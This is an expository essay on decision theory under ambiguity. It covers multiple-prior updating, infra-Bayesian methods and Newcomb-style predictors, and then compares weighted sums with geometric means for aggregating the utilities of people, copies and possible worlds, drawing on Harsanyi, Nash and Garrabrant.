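Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, left the agent's original set of distributions as it was and changed how the agent updates. After an observation, the agent keeps only some of its distributions, depending on its preferences, the observation and the options it had, and updates those by Bayes' rule. These rules let an agent make Ellsberg's choices and remain dynamically consistent after learning any event it had thought possible.

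In the urn problem, the agent could respond to "not yellow" by keeping only the distributions with b between 1/3 and 1/2. The probability of black then lies between 1/2 and 3/5. "Black or yellow" scores 1/2 and "red or yellow" scores 2/5, so the agent keeps its bet.

The same selection would be wrong for a choice between plain "red" and plain "black". Beforehand the agent values "red" at 1/3 and "black" at 1/6, so it prefers "red". After it learns "not yellow", the selected distributions would make "black" worth 1/2 and "red" worth 2/5, so it would switch to "black". To stick to its plan, the agent has to keep some distributions that give black a lower probability.

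Once yellow is ruled out, both problems offer the same choice between a win on red and a win on black. The agent has the same evidence in both but chooses red in one and black in the other, because the bets would have paid differently had the ball been yellow. It therefore gives up tree consequentialism, as Machina recommended for risk. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for such updates and confirm that they must depend on the available options, on an act that was optimal beforehand, or on both. The selected distributions change with the bets on offer, so it is hard to regard them simply as the agent's beliefs about the urn.

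### Infra-Bayesian updating

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of forum posts that began in August 2020. They wanted a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that constrains only some observations. For example, it might specify that every second ball will be red and put no restriction on the balls in between.

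To make updating consistent, Kosoy and Appel use more general sets, whose members are pairs (m, c). The measure m assigns weights to the outcomes that can still happen, and these weights need not add up to 1. The number c is the utility already accounted for by branches that did not happen. For each pair, the agent adds c to the act's weighted utility under m, and the lowest total is the act's score.

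When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates as follows:

1. For each b, it keeps weight 1/3 on red and weight b on black, without scaling them up to 1.
2. It adds to c whatever its bet would have earned on yellow. If the bet would have won, c is 2/3 − b. Otherwise it is 0.
3. It rescales the scores so that losing for certain is worth 0 and winning for certain is worth 1.

Suppose the bets would have won on yellow. Before rescaling, a bet that now wins on black is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, and a bet that now wins on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is at least 1/2. A certain loss scores 1/6 and a certain win scores 1. Subtracting 1/6 from each score and dividing by 5/6 gives the first row of the table. The same calculation with c = 0 gives the second row.

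| Payoff if the ball had been yellow | Value of winning on red | Value of winning on black |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In general, let V(f, g) be the earlier score of a plan that yields f if the observation occurs and g if it does not. The updated score of f is

[V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

For a fixed g, this subtracts one constant and divides by another, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it did beforehand, provided the divisor is above zero. The update is consistent for any set of distributions and any order in which information arrives, because it keeps the branches that did not happen. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, it violates tree consequentialism. Its advantage is that the agent does not have to select distributions to suit each problem, though it must know what its policy would have earned in those other branches.

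### Predictors

If a predictor responds to the agent's policy, no single distribution that ignores the policy can describe the world. Kosoy and Appel handle this by including one environment for each possible prediction. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the environment gives the agent an imaginary unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana. Such an environment is therefore never the worst case by which the policy is judged.

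Newcomb's problem has two environments, one in which the predictor expected one-boxing and one in which it expected two-boxing. A one-boxer gets $1 million in the first and Nirvana in the second, so its worst case is $1 million. A two-boxer gets Nirvana in the first and $1,000 in the second, so its worst case is $1,000. The agent takes one box because that policy has the better worst case.

This method depends on the agent having some chance of contradicting a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. In the environment where it expects the agent to take the $1,000, the large box is empty, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. The worst case is then $1,000 whatever the agent would have done with a full box, so the rule gives it no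 reason to adopt the policy that gets the million. The problem disappears if there is a tiny chance that the large box is full regardless of the prediction, because any chance of an unlimited reward is enough to remove the environment with the false prediction from consideration.

Nirvana therefore serves as a supposition rule, an assumption about which predictions can go with which policy. The maxmin axioms would apply equally well to a causal agent that held the contents of the boxes fixed and therefore took both boxes.

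### Several running copies

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, a hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations, including those of the agent's own program. It also determines which of these computations the physical world runs, and the agent's utility depends on their results. As in Dai's updateless theory, the agent never needs to assign a probability to being a particular copy.

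Two copies that run the same program on the same input produce the same result, and a set cannot contain that result twice. Suppose Beauty cares only about having a pleasant day, and her two wakings after tails are exactly alike. An agent that adds up the value of its wakings would hope for tails, but a physicalist agent would not care how the coin lands. It could still care about the number of wakings if that affected something else, such as a total that a bank's computer calculates.

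The theory also requires that running more computations never lowers utility. It therefore cannot represent an agent who would give something up just to stop a computer from simulating a person in pain.

Identical copies count only once if utility is defined on a set of results. A theorist could instead define utility on a list that keeps repetitions, and the second copy would then count as much as the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are compatible with both definitions, because they concern acts whose outcomes already have values.

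The worst-case rule does change how copies should randomise. The table again uses Dai's vaccine problem, in which button C gives the two copies different vaccines. It compares an agent that thinks vaccines A and B are equally likely to work with an agent that considers every probability possible.

| What the two copies do | Equal chances | Unknown chances, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Both press A | 1/2 | 0 |
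| One fair coin decides which vaccine both take | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Both press C | 1 | 1 |

With unknown chances, even a shared coin helps, because it hedges against choosing the wrong vaccine. Separate coins add a further 1/4 by sometimes giving the copies different vaccines. An agent with copies can therefore have two reasons to prefer a mixture, its evaluation rule and the way its copies' acts combine.

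Beauty also cannot settle the dispute over her credence in heads by keeping every answer between 1/3 and 1/2 and taking the worst case. If she were offered a coupon for 60p each time she woke, paying £1 on tails, she would compare the price with the lowest probability of tails, 1/2, and refuse. But if she wants to maximise her total winnings, her plan on Sunday was to buy at any price below about 67p. Using the whole range makes her more cautious but does not make her choices match the plan, because the coin is fair and the dispute is only about how to count her wakings.

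### Learning with sets of distributions

An agent that starts with many infra-Bayesian hypotheses needs to be able to learn which ones hold. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this in a simple setting where the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm has its own unknown set of outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from that set each round.

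The paper measures success by regret. If the best arm guarantees an average of at least 0.5 per round, the agent's regret after 1,000 rounds is 500 minus its expected earnings. The paper presents an algorithm called IUCB and proves upper bounds on its regret when the hypotheses have a certain linear structure, with a separate bound for problems where the best arm beats the others by a definite gap. For some special cases, it also proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm.

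*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a much wider class of problems, in which the adversary can also respond to everything that has happened. Its upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they are close enough to determine when regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds with an exponent below 1, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. The results apply to linear problems and to repeated tasks with finitely many states and acts. They do not guarantee that a computer could run the method in a reasonable time.

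One kind of hypothesis in the paper shows how little an agent may need to assume. For each state, it consists of a recommended act and a lower bound on the expected reward of that act plus a certain value of the next state. It places no constraint on the other acts.

These theorems require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true of the world, although a hypothesis that leaves most things open is much easier to satisfy than a full description. They also ensure only the guaranteed reward. If the second-best arm guarantees 0.4 but always yields 0.9, an agent that never discovers this can still have no regret.

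*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares the worst-case performance of infra-Bayesian agents with that of ordinary learning agents. This is the right test of whether the method achieves its aim, but it gives no independent reason to adopt that aim, because the ordinary agents are built to maximise average reward instead.

### Where the set and the worst case come from

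Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow any closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent maximises expected utility if the set has a single member, and judges an act by its worst possible outcome if the set contains every distribution. Rectangularity restricts the shape of the set but not the probabilities in it, and infra-Bayesian agents also have to start with some collection of hypotheses.

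The set is also unique only if we assume that the agent uses the worst case. Ellsberg's own rule of 1961 averages an act's lowest expected utility with its expected utility under a best estimate. Suppose an agent considers every proportion of black and yellow balls possible, estimates that there are 30 of each, and weights the two parts equally. Its score for a bet is halfway between the score at b = 1/3 and the lower of the scores at b = 0 and b = 2/3. Since expected utility is linear in b, this is the lower of the scores at b = 1/6 and b = 1/2, as in the first table. The agent therefore makes all the same choices as a more pessimistic agent with a narrower set, so choices alone do not reveal which proportions an agent thinks possible.

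The worst-case rule comes from uncertainty aversion. If the agent disliked hedging instead, the same argument would lead it to score acts by their highest expected utility. Ellsberg found that a minority of people prefer bets with unknown probabilities, and he considered that minority no less reasonable than the majority.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, do not claim that the worst-case rule is uniquely rational either. They ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites, two words they made up, and argue that it would be irrational to invent a probability and act on it. They also point out that someone could satisfy Savage's axioms and still believe that smoking is harmless. But they accept that the worst-case rule violates an axiom that seems eminently rational, and they suggest that a person who lacks information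 could instead leave some options unranked and fall back on a default. A health official who cannot estimate the risks of a new vaccine might follow common practice or prepare for the worst. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice in such a case.

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent's choice depends heavily on which probability distributions are in the set. The agent must decide whether to adopt a policy of paying $100 on tails, which would earn it $Z on heads. If it knows only that the probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, the policy's worst-case expected value is Z/4 − 75, so the agent pays if Z is above $300. The threshold is the same for the agent that knew the coin was fair and used risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p². If the interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3 instead, the threshold falls to $200.

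## Geometric averaging across people, copies and worlds (1950 to 2026)

An agent that uses maxmin expected utility has one utility function and several probability distributions. Members of a group that has to act together often agree on the probabilities but have different utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob both want an indivisible prize. Their utilities are (1, 0) if Alice gets it and (0, 1) if Bob does. A lottery that gives Alice the prize with probability p has expected utility p for her and 1−p for him.

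A group that adds these two numbers gets 1 for every p, so it is indifferent between all the lotteries. A group that multiplies them gets p(1−p), which is 0 if either person is sure to get the prize and reaches its maximum of 1/4 for a fair coin. This group prefers the coin toss to either of its outcomes, which violates betweenness and therefore independence. If each copy of an agent cares about its own fate, the agent also has to choose between adding and multiplying.

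### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* is the source of the main argument for adding. His theorem has three premises. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group obeys the Pareto condition, which requires it to find L at least as good as M whenever every member does. The forum writer Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, gives the resulting formula for the group's utility:

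V = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …,

where Uᵢ is member i's utility, b is any number and no aᵢ is negative.

The proof is short. If every member finds two lotteries equally good, the group does too, so V depends only on the members' expected utilities. When a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two. The group also maximises expected utility, so V averages in the same way. A function that preserves averages like this is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

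With a weighted sum, no choice of weights makes a compromise over the prize strictly best. The sum is wp + (1−w)(1−p), which is highest at p = 1 if w is above 1/2 and at p = 0 if w is below 1/2. If w is exactly 1/2, the group doesn't care who gets the prize.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. He accepted independence for each person but not for society, because a coin toss gives Bob a fair chance and handing the prize to Alice does not. The mother with one treat and two children also prefers to toss a coin, and Epstein and Segal's quadratic measure of welfare was one way to allow for that preference. A defender of Harsanyi can again count the procedure's fairness as part of the outcome, with the same risk of explaining away any counterexample.

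Wei Dai gave an example about consent rather than fairness. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% of it turned into staples. They consider merging into an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The merged AI would pursue whichever goal scored even slightly higher, so if both knew in advance which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to an even chance of each goal. A commenter suggested that they toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's utility function. That AI would satisfy independence, but no weighted sum of the founders' utilities produces their joint preference for the toss over either result.

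### Nash's product

John Nash had studied agreements between two people in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each has a utility function that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and both know what they will get if they fail to agree. The possible agreements include lotteries. Nash looked for a rule that selects one agreement in every such problem and satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
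- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the zero point or unit of either person's utility function.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not select does not change the one it selects.

The only such rule selects the agreement with the highest product of the two gains, each measured from what the person would get without an agreement. To prove this, we choose units so that this agreement gives each person a gain of 1. No possible agreement then has a total gain above 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such an agreement would raise the product. We then enlarge the problem to include every pair of gains that add up to at most 2. The enlarged problem is symmetric, so the symmetry and efficiency axioms require the rule to select (1, 1). Removing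 the added agreements cannot change the selection, so the rule also selects (1, 1) in the original problem.

Despite its name, the fourth axiom concerns removing options from a menu, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries. Nash's axiom is also open to dispute. Suppose a law limits Bob's chance of the prize to 1/2. Nash's rule still selects a fair coin, even though Bob's best possible chance has halved. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the axiom in 1975, and their rule would give Alice a 2/3 chance and Bob a 1/3 chance, which is two-thirds of the best possible chance for each.

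A two-member group that ranks all lotteries by the product of its members' expected gains follows the quadratic utility rule. The product is the sum of pᵢpⱼu₁(xᵢ)u₂(xⱼ) over all pairs of outcomes, where u₁ and u₂ are the members' gains in each outcome, so φ(x, y) is the average of u₁(x)u₂(y) and u₁(y)u₂(x). With three members the formula is cubic, and each further member raises the degree by one. Copies that randomise independently also produced such polynomials, because each copy tossed its own coin, but here there is only one draw and each person's expected gain adds a factor.

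### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the first in a series of forum posts, extended Nash's product to any number of members with unequal weights. The group calculates each member's expected utility and then takes a weighted geometric mean:

V(L) = U₁(L)^w₁ × U₂(L)^w₂ × …,

where the expected utilities are at least 0 and the weights add up to 1. If Alice has weight w, the score of the prize lottery is highest at p = w, so a member with two-thirds of the weight gets the prize two-thirds of the time. Under equal weights with two members, V is the square root of the product and ranks lotteries in the same order.

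His example against independence is a married couple, treated as one agent. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice finds it about as good as Boston. They plan to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta otherwise. The example doesn't give utilities, but the following ones fit it.

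| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.459 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta but prefer Atlanta when both options come with the same 80% chance of California, which violates independence. Adding the utilities would favour Boston both times, by 1 to 0.9 and by 1.40 to 1.38. Multiplying them makes a given gain count for more when the recipient has less, and the chance of California already gives Bob a high expected utility.

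If the offer falls through, a trader might ask the couple for a penny to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta. A couple who chose again from scratch would pay, since Boston now scores 0.25 and Atlanta 0.08. Garrabrant rejects updating, so his couple refuse because they still count the worlds in which Bob got California. He also suggests that even if they had never thought about what to do without the offer, they should work out what they would have planned and do that. Like Machina's agents, they then need a principled way to decide how far back to go.

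The geometric rule needs this commitment to whole policies, because applying it separately to each choice can make things worse for everyone. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two people could benefit from a project. After heads, the group chooses between utilities of (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0.1), and after tails between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 1). The rule picks the equal option each time, because its product is 0.16 against 0.10. But a policy of always taking the unequal option gives both people an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.4. A group that maximizes the sum of utilities takes the unequal option whether it chooses before or after the toss.

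### Replies on behalf of the sum

One commenter argued that the couple have an ordinary utility function over more detailed outcomes. If "Atlanta after losing the job offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", it can have a higher utility than "Boston after losing the job offer", and the couple satisfy independence.

This works for one fixed chance of the offer, but the couple's preference depends on that chance. If the chance is q, the product for the plan with Atlanta minus the product for the plan with Boston is (1−q)(0.27q − 0.17). The couple therefore prefer the Atlanta plan if q is above about 63% and the Boston plan if it is below that. A utility function over cities and job offers cannot reproduce this, because the facts in each outcome are the same for every q. The outcome would have to include the probability itself, and then almost any preference would satisfy independence.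 The commenter thought agents should care about events in the world, and so regarded this dependence on probabilities as a defect. Someone who shares Diamond's view would answer that a person's chances matter too.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice and Bob could both do better with a contract in which they move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. The reply was that the example concerns a large decision because efficient compensation may not be possible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows what can go wrong when compensation is possible but the model leaves it out. Suppose two people divide 100 tokens that are worth $1 each to Alice and $3 each to Bob. Nash's product ignores the difference in scale and gives them 50 each, worth $50 to her and $150 to him. If Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice $100, she would have $100 and he would have $200. The error comes from omitting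 payments, not from Nash's rule, since his efficiency axiom would exclude the equal division if payments were among the possible agreements.

The same commenter cited Harsanyi's theorem and argued that only a weighted sum counts as a group's preference, while other rules are mechanisms for reaching decisions. This argument assumes that preferences must satisfy independence, which is the point in dispute. But it does expose an awkward feature of the geometric rule. Under that rule, each member's preferences must satisfy independence so that the member has an expected utility, but the group's preferences can violate it. Defenders of the rule need to explain why a person should satisfy the axiom if a couple need not. Garrabrant answers that an individual with several conflicting interests may behave like the couple.

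### Geometric means at a single level

The geometric rule violates independence only because it takes two different averages. Suppose an agent takes just one, a geometric mean over the possible outcomes of a lottery:

u(x₁)^p₁ × u(x₂)^p₂ × …

The logarithm of this score is p₁ ln u(x₁) + p₂ ln u(x₂) + …, which is the expected utility of an agent whose utility function is ln u. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores, so maximizing the score and maximizing the expectation of ln u lead to the same choices, and these satisfy independence as long as every utility is above 0. If an outcome has a utility of 0, any chance of it brings the whole score to 0, which violates both continuity and independence. *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation* accepts that the two rules are mathematically equivalent but maintains, perhaps rightly, that they express different intuitions.

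Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* recommends considering the single-level mean for moral decisions, but also discusses a difficult case for it from Joe Carlsmith. A thousand people are in danger. One rescue plan will certainly save one person, chosen at random. The other has a 1% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The expected numbers saved are 1 and 10, but the geometric means are 1 and 0, so the single-level rule ranks the first plan higher. Yet each person's chance of survival is 0.1% under the first plan and 1% under the second, so all of them would choose the second.

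The two-level rule ranks the plans as the thousand people do. It calculates each person's expected utility before taking the geometric mean, so the plans score 0.001 and 0.01. In general, it satisfies the Pareto condition, because raising everyone's expected utility raises the mean. It therefore violates only one of Harsanyi's three premises, the independence of the group's preferences.

### Weights, zero points and units

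A utility function has no natural zero point or unit, so any rule that combines different people's utilities needs further information. Garrabrant compares how much information three such rules need. One of them, which he calls egalitarian, maximises the expected utility of the worst-off person.

| Rule | Weight of each person | Zero points | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
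| Lowest expected utility | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Weighted geometric mean | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Adding utilities requires deciding how a gain for Alice compares with a gain for Bob. If Bob's utilities are a thousand times as large, the group will do almost everything for him. The geometric mean avoids this, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand multiplies every option's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Garrabrant sees no principled way to fix the units but has more hope for the weights and the zero point. A person's weight might be the prior probability of being that person, and the zero point might be some default that the group can improve on for everyone.

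The choice of default can matter as much as the choice of units. Suppose Bob already has something worth k to him beyond the default, whoever gets the prize. If Alice gets the prize with probability p, the product becomes p(1−p+k), which is highest at p = (1+k)/2, or at p = 1 if k is greater than 1. With k = 0 the group tosses a fair coin, with k = 1/2 it gives Alice a 3/4 chance, and with k = 1 it gives her the prize. In bargaining, the zero point is what each person would get without an agreement, but this favours people who can do well alone or make effective threats. Copies with no history apart from each other, or people in different possible worlds, may have no such fallback. Garrabrant later listed where the zero points come from among the gaps in his theory.

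He also shows that the three rules can agree. If we take the lottery with the highest geometric mean and choose units so that everyone's expected utility there is 1, the same lottery also has the highest weighted sum and the highest minimum. In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that the argument did not show that this is the only lottery with this property. Garrabrant agreed and corrected the post, since uniqueness also requires everyone to end up with the same utility. The result reconciles the rules less than it may appear to, because the units are set using the lottery that the geometric mean has already picked. Someone who had another way of comparing Alice's gains with Bob's would have no reason to adopt these units.

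### An observer who might be anyone

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, which he first gave in 1953. As Harwood describes it, people must choose how to distribute income without knowing what place in society they will have. Someone who is equally likely to be anyone and maximises expected utility will rank societies by their average utility.

In 2010 the economists Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra examined the assumption that the observer treats all chances alike. The observer faces two lotteries, one over which person to be and one over what happens to society. Suppose the observer is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, and one of them will get a prize. If Alice is sure to get it, the observer has an even chance of getting it by being Alice. If a fair coin decides who gets it, the observer has the same chance, but now Alice and Bob each have an even chance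 too.

Their theorem assumes that an observer who imagines being a certain person adopts that person's preferences, and that independence holds for lotteries over identity. It does not require the observer to satisfy independence for lotteries over what happens to society. With some further conditions, the observer's score is

V = z₁φ₁(U₁(L)) + z₂φ₂(U₂(L)) + …,

where zᵢ is the chance of being person i and each φᵢ is an increasing function. If the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of chance, these functions are linear and V is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they are concave, the observer prefers to share the chances. With φ(x) = √x for both people, giving Alice the prize scores 1/2 and tossing a fair coin scores √(1/2), or about 0.71.

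The geometric rule is also a special case, at least when every expected utility is above 0. If each φᵢ is the natural logarithm, V is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean. Under scale invariance, changing the unit of Alice's utility must not affect any comparison. Multiplying her utility by a constant can then only add a constant to φ₁, and logarithms are the only increasing functions with this property. So once the zero points are settled, scale invariance selects a weighted geometric mean from this family of rules, while indifference between the two kinds of chance selects a weighted sum.

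Wei Dai objected to independence for uncertainty about which copy one is. In Grant and his colleagues' model, the observer satisfies independence for uncertainty about identity but may violate it for ordinary chance. Dai's objection still applies, because Alice and Bob both exist whichever of them the observer turns out to be. The formula accounts for interactions between them only if each person's utility already includes what happens to the other.

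### Where one world ends and another begins

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, another post in Garrabrant's series, generalises the rule beyond people. The agent takes arithmetic means within clusters and a geometric mean across them. A cluster might be one of a person's conflicting interests, a family, a species or an Everett branch. Within a cluster, the agent maximises the total without regard to how it is shared. One part can take everything if the clusters are too large, while an agent with clusters that are too small may do each act in proportion to its utility and never maximise anything. The post leaves the boundaries to context.

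In another example from the series, *Respecting Your Local Preferences*, an agent might be in any of five worlds. Part of it, with a weight of 2/3, wants to save the world, and the rest wants to play video games. In world i, the chance of saving the world is proportional to i times the share of time the agent spends trying. The part that wants to save the world cares about the total over all five worlds. The part that wants to play games can count as one cluster that adds up its playing time everywhere, or as five clusters that each want to play in their own world, and the best policy is quite different in the two cases.

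| World | Share of time spent trying, with one player | Share of time spent trying, with five players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

A single player doesn't mind giving up all its time in worlds 3 to 5, because it can play in worlds 1 and 2 instead, but the five players refuse such a trade. Garrabrant prefers the five-player model because the desire to play is a desire to play in one's own world, and the player in world 5 gets nothing from a game in world 1. That seems right for this example. But the geometric formula does not determine which model to use, since both models use it and both give the desire to play a total weight of 1/3.

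The clusters can also be hypotheses about the world, as in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*. Suppose an agent gives 70% of its credence to hypotheses on which act A is best and 30% to hypotheses on which B is best. If the utility under each hypothesis is the probability that the agent does the act that is best under it, the weighted geometric mean is p^0.7 × (1−p)^0.3, where p is the probability of doing A. This is highest at p = 0.7, so the agent does each act with the probability that it is best, which statisticians call Thompson sampling. The advantage is that the agent sometimes tests its less likely hypotheses. An agent that maximises its expected reward each day may never do an act that it believes will get it eaten by wolves, and so may never learn that there are no wolves.

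This is a good reason to randomise when the agent will choose many times, but not when it will choose only once. If the best act is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, doing A for certain has an expected reward of 0.7, while randomising has 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

### Two copies and one prize

If a machine copies an agent and both copies care about the same thing, such as whether at least one of them gets a vaccine that works, they have the same utility function U. Their geometric average, U^w × U^(1−w), is then U, so the geometric rule reduces to expected utility over whole policies. The weighted sum and the minimum also rank policies as U does. The copies still gain from tossing separate coins in the vaccine problem, but only because the value of each copy's act depends on what the other does.

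Suppose each copy cares only about itself, and there is one indivisible prize worth 1. The copies could let the original have it, let one shared coin decide, or each toss a separate coin and claim the prize on heads. With separate coins, a copy gets the prize only if it alone claims it.

| Policy | Original | Clone | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original gets the prize | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
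| One shared fair coin decides | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

Under the sum, the first two policies are equally good and the third is worse, because it wastes the prize half the time. Under the product and the minimum, the shared coin is best, and the third policy is better than giving the original the prize for certain.

The disagreement disappears if nothing distinguishes the copies. If each copy can only use its own coin to claim the prize with some probability q, each has an expected utility of q(1−q). The sum is then 2q(1−q), the product is q²(1−q)² and the minimum is q(1−q), so all three are highest at q = 1/2. Whenever identical copies follow the same policy in symmetric positions, they have equal expected utilities, so any rule that increases with everyone's utility ranks the policies the same way. The choice of rule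 matters only if a policy can favour one copy, for example by referring to the original.

A copy that doesn't know whether it is the original is in much the same position as Harsanyi's observer. If it thinks each possibility equally likely and cares only about itself, it values the three policies at 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives the same ranking as the sum. To prefer the shared coin to letting the original have the prize, it would have to treat the chance from the coin as better than the chance of being the original. It has no obvious reason to do that, since its own chance of the prize is the same either way. It would have a reason if it also cared about the other copy, or about fairness between them, but then its utility function would depend on more than what happens to it.
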